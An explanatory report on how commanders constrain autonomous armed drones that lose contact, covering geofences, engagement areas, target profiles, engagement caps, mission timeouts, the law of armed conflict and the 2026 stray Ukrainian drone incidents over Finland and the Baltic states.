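# Limits in space, time and target class on autonomous drones

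## Uncrewed vehicles out of contact and the limits set on them

Autonomous drones are uncrewed aircraft whose onboard software can fly some or all of a mission without a remote pilot. Armed forces want them partly for places where radio does not work. The people who launch an armed drone there can neither correct it nor call it back, so they have to rely on the limits they set before launch. These limits define the area where the drone may fly and use force, the period for which it may do so, and the kind of object it may attack.

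Such a drone is an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it selects and engages targets (applies force to them) without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, both use nearly this wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes two related categories that the department also recognises. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as a fire-and-forget missile does. A human-supervised weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it.

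Supervision needs a working link. When the link fails, a human-supervised weapon either stops using force or becomes fully autonomous until the link is restored, depending on how people programmed it beforehand.

### How contact fails, and what passes to software

A vehicle is out of contact when it can neither receive orders nor report back. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth as causes. Jamming, the most common form of electronic warfare against drones, overwhelms the signal with noise on the same frequency. A hill blocks the signal completely. Distance weakens it, and in open air doubling the range cuts the received power to a quarter.

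The Earth's curvature limits the range of a direct radio link to a drone. This range in kilometres is usually approximated as 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a 10-metre mast and a drone at 100 metres, the range is about 54 km. If the drone drops to 25 metres to stay below enemy radar, the range falls to about 34 km. A satellite relay can extend the link beyond the horizon, but an enemy can jam that too. Commanders also sometimes order radio silence because transmitting reveals the sender's position.

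Most of today's drones are useless when they lose contact with their operators; according to CSIS, they fall out of the sky or drift off course. This is because people still do much of the work. CSIS counts three to six people per first-person-view drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Once the link is lost, either software does what those people would have done after take-off, or it doesn't get done.

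Four decisions make up most of that work:

- Route: how to get to the area and back, around terrain and enemy defenses, often without satellite navigation.
- Search: where to point the sensors, and for how long.
- Target selection: whether an object that the sensors have picked up is one the drone may attack.
- Attack: whether to release a weapon (or dive, if the drone is itself the weapon), and when to break off.

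Only the last two make a drone an autonomous weapon system. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) expressly excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target a person has already chosen.

It is hard to tell how much of this is in service. CSIS writes that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, and a few pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means something narrower than "true end-to-end autonomy". Narrow systems do exist, and some are decades old. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx gun, the Patriot missile system and Harpy-class loitering munitions as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human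 trigger pull for each shot. None of this requires modern AI, so these weapons may not be covered by a Pentagon official's statement, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets.

### Two types of aircraft

Loitering munitions are expendable uncrewed aircraft that wait over an area, detect a target and explode into it. Bode and Watts (2023) note their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. With most existing models, a human still authorizes each strike, according to Royal Holloway's *Dr Tom Watts publishes new report on loitering munitions*, so a lost link removes the last check on most of them. The Harpy, the classic exception, homes in on enemy radar emissions without needing human approval in flight.

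Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters and carry sensors or missiles for them. The nearest human may be a pilot a few dozen kilometres away, so the link is shorter than one to a ground station, but jamming and radio silence can still cut it.

Loitering munitions and collaborative combat aircraft call for somewhat different limits. A loitering munition can strike once and does not come back, so a limit on the number of attacks matters only for a group of them. A collaborative combat aircraft can carry several weapons and has to fly home, so it must still be authorized to fly after its authority to use force ends.

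### One order, four kinds of instruction

From here on, this report uses an invented example. Four uncrewed aircraft enter an engagement area of 20 by 30 km. They may use force there for 40 minutes, against mobile air-defense radars, and may carry out at most four engagements in total. After entry, they have no contact with their commander.

The area covers 600 square kilometres, or 150 for each aircraft if they divide it evenly. A truck-mounted radar moving at 40 km/h travels about 27 km in 40 minutes, more than the width of the area. A radar that scouts saw before launch may therefore have left, and others may have arrived, so the commander cannot simply give the aircraft a list of positions. Civilian vehicles may also have entered or left the area.

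The commander's order might read:

> *Intent.* Transport aircraft cross this area at 14:00. Enemy missiles must not be able to threaten them.
>
> *Task.* Search the engagement area and destroy the mobile air-defense radars in it.
>
> *Preferences.* Attack radars that are transmitting before silent ones. Save fuel where possible.
>
> *Limits.* Use force only inside the engagement area, only from 13:10 to 13:50, only against mobile air-defense radars, and no more than four times in all.

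A task is a goal that can go unmet without anyone breaking a rule. For example, aircraft sent to find radars leave if they find none. A preference, such as saving fuel, is something the software may give up, for instance to reach a radar that is transmitting. A hard limit is one that people set before or during a mission and that the vehicle's own software may not relax. An aircraft out of contact cannot receive new limits, so only those already on board apply.

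In software, a strong preference is easy to mistake for a limit because it usually has the same effect. Suppose the program scores each possible action, with 10 points for destroying a radar and minus 3 for every kilometre outside the engagement area. Attacking a radar 2 km beyond the boundary scores 10 − 6 = 4 and doing nothing scores 0, so the aircraft attacks. A heavier penalty makes this rarer, but a valuable enough target can still outweigh it. With a hard limit, the program first removes every action that would use force outside the area, and scores only the rest. Formally, the program picks the action *a* with the highest score *U(a)* from a set *A* of permitted actions, where preferences are part of *U* and limits determine *A*.

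Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, without a score or boundary. It guides subordinates when the plan fails.

Suppose that at 13:48 a radar starts transmitting 1 km outside the engagement area, close enough to guide missiles at the transports. An officer who had read the first line of the order would want to act, and might be free to in armies that practise mission command. The aircraft do not attack the radar, because their task does not cover it and the limits rule it out, even if an attack would serve the purpose of the order.

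### The three limits and the cap

Technicians load the task and the limits into the aircraft as mission parameters. The limit in space usually combines a geofence, which is a boundary in coordinates that the vehicle must stay inside or outside, with an engagement area, where it may use force. The engagement area is usually smaller than the area where the vehicle may fly, since the aircraft needs room to approach, turn and go home.

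People use the term "restricted engagement area" in two senses, so an order has to state which one applies. It can mean an area where force is forbidden altogether, or one where force is allowed only under stated conditions, such as only against a radar that is transmitting at that moment. If a commander draws a circle around a town and means the first, but the technician who loads it assumes the second, the aircraft may attack inside the town, and nobody can call them off because they are out of contact.

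The limit in time is the mission timeout, when the authority to fly, search or use force expires. Each authority can expire at a different time. In the example, the authority to use force ends at 13:50, but the aircraft may stay in the air long enough to return.

The target class is the kind of object the vehicle may engage, here mobile air-defense radars. The target profile is the sensor pattern the software uses to decide whether an object belongs to that class. The ICRC lists shape, infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of travel as typical elements of a profile. Because the aircraft selects targets by profile, it could attack an object outside the class the commander had in mind if that object fits the profile, perhaps a weather radar on a truck.

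A cap on engagements accompanies the limits on space, time and target class. It counts targets attacked, so firing two missiles at one radar uses one engagement. That matches the ICRC's reading of the law, under which each instance of selecting and engaging an object is one attack, whether it involves one strike or several at once. A cap for a whole group is hard to apply if the aircraft also cannot communicate with each other, because none can track how many engagements the others have used. The simplest solution is to allow each aircraft one engagement.

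These limits are close to those the ICRC wants in a new treaty: limits on the type of target, the duration, the geographic scope and the number of engagements. Under US policy, engagements should already stay within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. The ICRC would also require that no civilians or civilian objects be present, a condition missing from the order above.

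### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

Three rules come up repeatedly in arguments about such limits. All three appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

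ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists military radars, missiles, tanks and warships as military objectives by nature, and contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily. A vehicle out of contact could well strike the bus after it had returned to civilian use. The ICRC therefore wants to confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a restriction that earlier drafts of a UN text contained but the July 2026 draft omits.

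Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack on a radar can pass this test in an empty field but fail it if the same radar is beside an apartment block. If the aircraft attack radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defense system, ICRC accepts that the commander may assess the military advantage of each strike in light of that larger attack. The commander must assess unrelated strikes separately.

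The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Loss of contact interferes most with the duty to cancel or suspend, because a commander cannot call off a vehicle he cannot reach. The ICRC holds that neither advance instructions nor a self-deactivation mechanism is a sufficient precaution on its own. Its proposed rules would still allow some weapons that a human cannot supervise. Where supervision and timely intervention are not feasible, the rules would require an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism in addition to the other limits.

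The duties under all three rules fall on people. Since the commander does not know which object will trigger a strike, the ICRC argues that he must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when he activates the weapon, covering the whole area and period and allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. In the example, he must consider any radar, or anything that might pass for one, anywhere in 600 square kilometres at any point in 40 minutes. The ICRC's position treats the attack as beginning at activation, and it acknowledges that views on this diverge. But with the link gone, activation is the last point at which a human can judge anything, even if the attack is dated from the moment of the strike.

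### Technical and operational predictability

Such a judgment depends on how well the commander can foresee what the aircraft will do. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, considers both technical and operational predictability.

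Technical predictability is how well one can predict the way the system will process a given input. It is high if engineers can say in advance whether the software will classify a particular radar signal at a particular strength as an air-defense radar.

Operational predictability is the degree to which one can anticipate what the system will do in a real setting and what effects it will have. It depends on the terrain, the weather, the enemy and passers-by as well as the software, so an aircraft that classifies every radar correctly can still kill the passengers of a bus that pulled up beside one a minute before the strike.

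## Limits in space: geofences and engagement areas

A limit in space lets the commander ignore everything beyond the boundary, as long as the aircraft and their weapons stay inside it. Whether they do depends partly on how the commander draws the boundary and partly on how accurately each aircraft can work out its own position.

### Flight area, engagement area and effects

A geofence can be a keep-in fence, which the vehicle must stay inside, or a keep-out fence, which it must stay outside. Either kind can be described with a few numbers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists three common forms: a polygon defined by the coordinates of its corners, a rectangle defined by minimum and maximum latitude and longitude, and a circle defined by a center point and a radius. A mission usually needs several fences. In the example, one polygon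 could surround the whole flight area, with a keep-out circle around each town inside it.

The flight area limits where the aircraft can go and the engagement area limits where it can attack targets, but neither limits where a weapon's effects land. If an aircraft hits a radar 100 metres inside the engagement area with a warhead that throws dangerous fragments 200 metres, some fragments land outside that area, where the order did not authorise an attack and the commander did not assess the risk. To prevent this, the software has to check that the aircraft is inside the flight area, that the target is inside the engagement area, and that a circle around the target also fits inside the engagement area. The circle's radius should be the reach of the weapon's effects plus its usual miss distance.

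Air-defense crews work under a similar restriction. Estonia's defense minister, Martin Herem, said in ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) that anti-aircraft guns cannot fire in every direction because everything they fire comes back down. According to Herem, Estonia also avoids firing towards Russia and Russia avoids firing towards Estonia, so some drones fly along the border without being shot down. Restricting where fire may land therefore also protects some targets that are well within range.

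### Kill boxes, restrictive fire areas and no-strike lists

Armies drew areas like these on maps long before they loaded them into drones. The US definitions are in *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on how the services coordinate their fire.

| Measure | What it allows or forbids | Closest equivalent on a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Kill box | Aircraft may attack surface targets in a block of space without further coordination with the commander who set it up | Engagement area |
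| Restrictive fire area | Nobody may deliver fire, or effects of fire, beyond stated restrictions without coordinating with the headquarters that set them | Area where force is allowed only under conditions, such as against a transmitting radar |
| No-fire area | Nobody may deliver fire or its effects into the area, with two exceptions | Area where force is forbidden |
| No-strike list | Protected objects that forces may not target | Keep-out circle for effects around each object |

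The kill box is the closest to what the four aircraft have. It also keeps other aircraft and ground forces out, so that the attackers do not hit their own side. According to ALSSA, the US centre that writes tactics manuals shared by the services, kill boxes in the 1991 Gulf War were about 30 nautical miles (56 km) long and slightly less in width. Each covered more than four times the 600 square kilometres in the example. But pilots carried out the attacks in those boxes, and the current manual warns that a kill box does not authorize indiscriminate fire. The pilot still has to identify the target, whereas an autonomous aircraft relies on the target profile to do so.

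The two senses of "restricted engagement area" differ in the same way as the US terms "restrictive fire area" and "no-fire area". An order that used the US terms would avoid the misunderstanding about the circle around the town.

The no-fire area has two exceptions. The headquarters that set it up can approve fire into it for a particular mission, and a commander whose troops are attacked from inside it may fire back with the minimum force needed if he decides they need immediate protection. A drone out of contact cannot ask for approval, and the order in the example does not let software decide whether fire is necessary to protect troops. The simplest way to translate the order into software is to drop both exceptions, which makes the no-fire area stricter for the drone than for a crewed aircraft.

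A no-strike list contains objects, so staff have to draw a no-strike area around each one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that if staff fail to do this, attacks on nearby targets may kill civilians or damage civilian objects. A drone out of contact also has only the list from its last upload. If doctors open a field hospital in a school after that upload, the drone will not have a no-strike area around the school.

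The manual recommends placing no-fire and restrictive fire areas on identifiable terrain where possible. If a boundary follows a river, a pilot who loses his navigation can still see that he is about to cross it. A geofence, by contrast, consists only of coordinates, and software can enforce it only by comparing them with other coordinates.

### How software tests a position

Take the engagement area as a rectangle with corners at (0, 0), (20, 0), (20, 30) and (0, 30), in kilometres. An aircraft at (15, 12) is flying due east at 250 m/s, roughly the speed of an airliner. Each time a new position arrives, the software goes through steps like these:

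1. **Check the position data.** The software looks at how old the position is and how large its error may be. The example fence in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026), a four-cornered polygon that an autonomous aircraft may not leave, takes the receiver's horizontal and vertical accuracy as inputs as well as its position and speed.
2. **Check the height.** The aircraft has to be above the floor of the permitted area and below its ceiling.
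3. **Check whether the aircraft is inside the polygon.** The software draws an imaginary line from the aircraft in any direction and counts the edges that it crosses. An odd number means that the aircraft is inside, and an even number means that it is outside. From (15, 12), a line running east crosses one edge. From (23, 12) it crosses none, and from (−3, 12) it crosses two.
4. **Measure the distance to the nearest edge.** If an edge runs from *A* to *B* and the aircraft is at *P*, the nearest point on the edge is *A* + *t*(*B* − *A*), where *t* = (*P* − *A*)·(*B* − *A*) / |*B* − *A*|². The software sets *t* to 0 if it comes out negative and to 1 if it comes out above 1, so that the point stays on the edge. It repeats this for all four edges and keeps the shortest distance, here 5 km.
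5. **Project the path forward.** At 250 m/s, the aircraft will reach the eastern edge in 20 seconds unless it turns.

For a keep-out fence the third step works the other way round, and the aircraft has to be outside.

Testing one position at a time can miss a crossing. If the receiver reports once a second, the aircraft moves 250 metres between reports, and it can cut the corner of a keep-out area without ever reporting a position inside it. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a test that catches this. The test draws a line through the previous and current positions, computes where it meets the line along a fence edge, and checks whether that point lies both between the two positions and on the edge itself.

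That test detects a crossing only after it has happened, so the software also needs to warn of one in advance. The design in *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) projects a virtual cone from the drone along its heading. If anything is inside the cone, the software sets off an alarm and sends a stop message to the flight controller. Because the cone widens with distance, it also covers paths slightly to the left and right of the current one.

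Geofencing doesn't take much computing. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) compared automatically drawn polygons with more complex shapes that fit buildings more tightly, using 1,309 fences in an urban setting. In simulation, the tighter fence took 3.4 seconds to compute and the polygon took 0.7. Planners can avoid this delay by preparing fences before take-off. Checking for a violation took about 6 milliseconds. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s moves 1.5 metres in that time, far less than the distance it needs to turn.

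### The safety margin

An aircraft that starts to turn when it reaches the fence will end up outside. The fence therefore needs an inner boundary, and *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) defines one for a small drone that makes brief weightless flights. The drone must stay inside the outer fence even if something fails. The inner boundary encloses the largest volume from which the drone is sure to come down inside the outer fence if its motors are cut. If the drone leaves this inner volume, a separate system cuts the power.

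A jet keeps going when its engine stops, so its inner boundary has to leave room for a turn instead. Suppose foreign airspace begins at the edge of the 600 square kilometres, so that the engagement area is also the limit for flying. The margin *m* is then

*m* = *v*² / (*g* · tan *φ*) + *v* · *t* + *e*

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), *φ* is the bank angle, *t* is the reaction time and *e* is the position error. The values below are invented for illustration.

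An aircraft flying straight at a geofence has to turn through 90 degrees to fly along it, which carries it forward by one turn radius. For a level turn at 250 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is 62,500 / (9.81 × 1.73) metres, or about 3.7 km. Two seconds for the software and controls to react add 0.5 km, and a position error of 300 metres adds 0.3 km, for a total margin of about 4.5 km.

Taking 4.5 km off every side leaves a rectangle of 11 by 21 km in which the aircraft can move freely. That is 231 square kilometres, or about 39% of the full area. This slightly overstates the free area, since an aircraft flying into a corner has to turn away from two edges and needs more room. The aircraft at (15, 12), which is 5 km from the edge, has about two seconds left before it must act.

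The look-ahead time has to suit the aircraft. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* sets a minimum time to the fence of 5, presumably in seconds. This may be plenty for a small drone, but the jet covers only 1.25 km in 5 seconds and needs about 18 seconds' warning.

A steeper bank recovers some of the lost space. Banking at 75 degrees cuts the turn radius to 1.7 km and raises the free area to 62%, but the airframe then has to bear almost four times its weight instead of twice. The software can also recover space by taking the aircraft's direction into account. An aircraft that approaches the fence at an angle *θ* needs only *r*(1 − cos *θ*) to turn parallel to it, where *r* is the turn radius. At 30 degrees that is 0.5 km instead of 3.7 km, so the aircraft can use much of the outer strip as long as it flies roughly along the edge.

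*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of the VISTA, an F-16 modified for research, with software that overrides the pilot near a limit (a run-time monitor, like NASA's Safeguard for small drones). The software used a measure of the time to collision with the fence. When the pilot flew towards the fence, the software turned the jet parallel to it, and for about 30 seconds it blocked his attempts to bank back. It returned control once he steered away. He then rolled to 75 degrees the other way and turned hard at the fence with the nose dropping. The software again kept the jet inside, while also holding it above a minimum altitude and within its load limits. These flights are good evidence that software can steer a jet away from a fence even when the pilot is working against it, but weaker evidence of what happens when the jet's measured position is wrong.

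If there is room, planners can avoid the problem by moving the flight fence outwards. Moving it 4.5 km on each side enlarges the flight area to 29 by 39 km, or 1,131 square kilometres, and the aircraft can then move freely over all 600 square kilometres of the engagement area. This nearly doubles the mission's airspace, and the commander has to consider what would happen if an aircraft crashed anywhere in it.

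### When satellite navigation fails

Without satellite signals, an aircraft can fall back on inertial navigation, which tracks its position by measuring accelerations and rotations and adding them up from the last known position. Small measurement errors also add up. A good aircraft system typically drifts by one nautical mile (1.85 km) per hour, or 1.2 km after 40 minutes. Using that figure instead of the 0.3 km above increases the margin to about 5.4 km and shrinks the free area to 9.2 by 19.2 km, about 29% of the full area.

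The drift starts when the aircraft loses the signals, not when it enters the area. If it loses them an hour before entry, the error at the end of the 40 minutes is 3.1 km and the free area is down to 14%. The same sums look quite different for a propeller-driven loitering munition at 50 m/s, which can turn within 150 metres:

| Aircraft and navigation | Turn radius (km) | Reaction (km) | Position error (km) | Margin (km) | Free area |
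|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet, satellite | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 39% |
| Jet, inertial for 40 minutes | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 29% |
| Jet, inertial for 100 minutes | 3.7 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 14% |
| Munition, satellite | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 91% |
| Munition, inertial for 40 minutes | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 77% |

Most of the jet's margin is turning room, while most of the munition's is position error. The last row is probably too favourable, because a cheap, expendable aircraft is unlikely to carry a good inertial system. Manufacturers usually quote drift as a median, so about half of all flights drift further than the quoted figure. A fence that should hold 95 times out of 100 needs roughly twice the allowance for drift.

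The same error affects the use of force. An aircraft locates a target by measuring its direction and distance from itself, so if the aircraft's estimate of its own position is off by 1.2 km, its estimate of the target's position is too. A radar that the software places just inside the engagement area may be more than a kilometre outside it.

When an aircraft detects that it has lost satellite signals, its software can widen the margin minute by minute. A false position with a small reported error is worse, because the software runs all five steps correctly on the wrong numbers, and an aircraft 30 km outside the fence can pass the test. Comparing the satellite position with the inertial one reveals the false position only if the two differ by much more than the expected drift.

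### Drones that strayed in 2026

Errors much larger than 1.2 km occur in war. In 2026 Ukraine attacked Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russian oil ports near the borders of Estonia and Finland, and some of its drones ended up in the neighbouring NATO countries.

The clearest official finding comes from Finland, where four drones came down in the spring. According to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), three were found in late March, at Kouvola, Luumäki and Parikkala, and one in April at Iitti. On 9 September, the police and border guard announced that the drones had come from Ukraine and that nobody had aimed them at Finland. Strong jamming of satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown them off course, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. All four carried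 explosives, but only one exploded when it fell. Nobody was hurt, and the prosecutor closed the case.

Kouvola is tens of kilometres inside Finland, so the drone that fell there was off by more than ten times the inertial drift in the example. The reported wind may help explain the error. A drone that navigates only by compass and airspeed cannot measure the wind, and a side wind of 10 m/s carries it 36 km off course in an hour. This is a guess, because the Finnish authorities did not say what backup navigation the drones had.

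Early reports were not always accurate. Finnish police first identified one of the drones as an AN196, DW reported, but Defence24's *Fallen drone mystery* later quoted investigators as saying the drones were significantly smaller than the models officials had named.

Three drones came down in the Baltic states within about 48 hours in March. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes one that crashed in southern Lithuania on the night of 23 March after flying over Belarus, one that exploded in south-eastern Latvia at about 2:30 a.m. on 25 March, and one that hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station at 3:43 a.m. the same night. The Latvian National Armed Forces' *Work at the site of the crashed drone in Latvia* confirms from the wreckage that the drone in Latvia was Ukrainian and had flown in from Russia. The statement notes that Russian electronic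 warfare can change a drone's path, but does not say that it did so in this case.

Later incidents had larger consequences. After stray drones entered Latvia on 7 May, the defense minister resigned and the government fell within days (KURV, *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports*). On 19 May a Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia about 15 minutes after it crossed the border. The Estonian military reported heavy jamming and false satellite signals at the time (Global News, *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace*, 2026). Another drone crossed into south-eastern Estonia on 1 September, and the air force commander called its behaviour "unpredictable" (ERR News, *Drone crossed Estonia's border in southeast, says air force commander*).

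The incidents continued into the autumn. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 11 November. One crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia, and Herem said nobody could give a substantiated explanation for it. On 27 November a drone briefly entered Latvia. Cole (2026) wrote in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that the Latvian military had not identified its origin.

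Herem counted 39 drones entering Estonia, on 12 days, up to the end of November. Six of them came down there, including the one the Romanian pilot shot down. He compares this with the thousands of drones that attacked Russian targets near Estonia over the same period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 2% are known to have entered Estonia. The real share could be higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. Even 2% is a high failure rate for a limit that drones are never supposed to cross, though it would be low for most equipment.

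Interference may not explain all of these cases. Herem also mentions human or technical errors in a drone's settings and damage from Russian air defenses, and the surviving wreckage has not established the cause. It is also unclear whether Russia is steering the drones into NATO countries on purpose. A spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry says in the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) that it is. Military Times considered it equally possible that the incursions were a by-product of Russia protecting its own ports. A commander planning a mission would want to know whether the steering is deliberate, because an opponent who could control a drone's direction would choose the worst one, rather than scattering drones in all directions as accidental errors do.

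These reports also do not say that any of the drones had a geofence or selected its own targets, so the incidents don't show a geofence failing. But a geofence would have relied on the same navigation, so it probably would not have kept the drones out of Finland unless it came with an instruction for when the drone's position is uncertain. The order in the example could tell the drone to stop using force and fly home if the estimated position error exceeds 2 km. This works only if the software can tell that the error has grown, and flying home also requires some idea of where home is.

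### A target that crosses the boundary

Even with perfect navigation, a geofence can leave it unclear whether an attack is allowed. Suppose an aircraft finds a truck-mounted radar 200 metres inside the engagement area, driving towards the edge at 40 km/h. The aircraft fires a missile that takes 30 seconds to arrive. The truck covers 333 metres in that time, so the missile hits it 133 metres outside the area.

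If the limit applies only at the moment of release, the attack was within the rules. This interpretation is easy to program, but it undermines the purpose of the limit, because the commander considered the risk to civilians only inside the boundary. It also fits badly with the US manual, whose no-fire areas and restrictive fire areas cover the effects of fire as well as the firing.

The limit could apply until impact instead. The missile would then need to track its position and break off if the truck crosses the line. It would still have to crash, possibly with no safe place within reach. This is more practical for a loitering munition, which is itself the aircraft and can sometimes pull out of its dive and resume the search, though not in the last second or two.

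Human commanders have more freedom to fire across a boundary. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, units normally coordinate with the neighbouring unit first, but in some situations a commander can decide to fire without doing so at an enemy he has positively identified. Their manual advises using direct or observed fire in such cases, so that somebody can see what it hits. In the example, no commander can make that decision for the aircraft or watch the result.

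A buffer is therefore the most workable solution. The software blocks weapon release if the target could reach the boundary before impact, with an allowance for position error and the weapon's effects. Adding the truck's 333 metres of travel, a 300-metre position error and 200 metres for fragments gives a buffer of about 0.8 km. Attacks on moving trucks remain possible in 87% of the engagement area, or 73% after 40 minutes without satellite navigation. Parked radars need a smaller buffer, provided that their crews cannot pack up and drive off within 30 seconds. The drawback is that the drone cannot attack a radar truck driving 700 metres inside the boundary, or one whose crew has learned where the boundary is and parked just beyond it.

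## Limits in time: mission timeouts and expiry of authority

A radar crew can avoid attack by parking outside the engagement area, or by hiding inside it until 13:50, when the aircraft's authority to use force expires. Commanders accept this because the information they used to approve the attack becomes less reliable the longer the aircraft are out of contact. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes autonomous action as what a system does without human intervention from one time to another. A time limit fixes the end of that interval, and an armed drone needs several such limits.

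### Five clocks

The settings below are invented for the example.

| Clock | What it limits | Setting | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | How long the aircraft may look for new targets | 13:46 | It stops looking, but may finish an attack on a radar it has already found |
| Use of force | How long it may attack | 13:50 | It blocks weapon release and leaves |
| Last contact | How long it may act on old orders | 60 minutes after the last genuine message | It stops using force and starts its lost-link routine |
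| Fuel or battery | How long it can fly | About 14:00, with just enough left to get home | It flies home |
| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | How long a weapon stays dangerous | One minute after a missile's release | The missile destroys itself |

The search clock runs out four minutes before the authority to use force does because an aircraft needs time to identify a radar, get into position and fire. If it searched until 13:50, it could start attacks it had no time to finish.

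The last-contact clock restarts with every message. If the link works until the aircraft enter the area at 13:10, the clock runs until 14:10 and makes no difference, because the authority to use force expires at 13:50. If jamming cuts the link at 12:40, the clock runs out at 13:40, ten minutes before that authority expires. This is reasonable, since the commander lost the chance to cancel the attack half an hour earlier than planned. The drawback is that an enemy can shorten the attack by jamming the link for long enough.

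Fuel is the only time limit that a software fault cannot extend, but it is a poor substitute for the others. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* gives the Mini Harpy an endurance of 120 minutes, while a seller's page, Palladyne AI's *Mini HARPY*, gives at least 80. The manufacturer designed it for long flights so that it could wait for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. A commander who relied on its fuel to end the attack would be authorising force for 80 minutes, or perhaps 120. Running out of fuel also ends only the flight and may leave a live warhead on the ground. Most of the drones that came down in Finland did not explode.

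The last time limit deals with that remaining danger. A treaty on land mines, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), defines three mechanisms for it. Self-destruction destroys the munition, and self-neutralization makes it inoperable but leaves it intact. Self-deactivation happens when an essential component, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted. It needs no working timer, so it is a useful backup.

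*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a weapon operating outside its limits could stop, destroy itself or return to a set area. The right response depends on the vehicle. Stopping suits a ground vehicle, but an aircraft that stops will fall on whatever is below it.

### How quickly an approval goes stale

Boulanin and colleagues call time a critical factor in unpredictability because the longer a weapon operates, the more likely it is that civilians have entered the area or soldiers have surrendered. They therefore want strict limits on duration. For weapons that operate for long periods, they also want narrower target profiles and tighter limits in space.

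Some information goes out of date at a rate that is easy to calculate. CIMSEC (2024), a forum for naval analysis, describes how naval planners draw a circle around a ship's last known position and expand its radius at the ship's top speed.

For a truck moving at 40 km/h, the circle covers 140 square kilometres after 10 minutes. After 21 minutes it is as large as the whole engagement area, and after 40 minutes it covers about 2,200 square kilometres. Doubling the time quadruples the area. Roads and terrain keep the truck out of much of that circle, but the same calculation applies to every civilian vehicle nearby.

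Other facts, such as whether a farm is still empty, have no top speed. A simple model treats the commander's whole picture as something that decays at a constant rate. If *h* is its half-life, the probability that everything that mattered to the approval is still true after a time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With an invented half-life of 90 minutes, the probability after 40 minutes is 2^(−40/90), or 73%. Most strikes would come earlier than that, so the average over the period is higher:

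| Length of authority | Picture still holds at the end | Average over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 96% |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 93% |
| 40 minutes | 73% | 86% |
| 80 minutes | 54% | 75% |

A result of 73% does not mean that 27% of strikes would be unlawful, because some changes to the picture, such as a bus arriving 15 km from any radar, would not affect a strike. The model is more useful for choosing a timeout. A commander who wants a 90% probability that the picture holds until the end can allow only about 14 minutes, or needs a picture with a half-life of 4.4 hours.

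The probability starts to fall when scouts collect the information, not when the aircraft arrive. If the scouts last looked at 12:40, the probability is down to 79% at 13:10 and 58% by 13:50. Sending two pairs of aircraft for 40 minutes each, with a new look at the area before the second pair enters, keeps the probability at 73% or above. With one pair authorized for 80 minutes, it falls to 54%.

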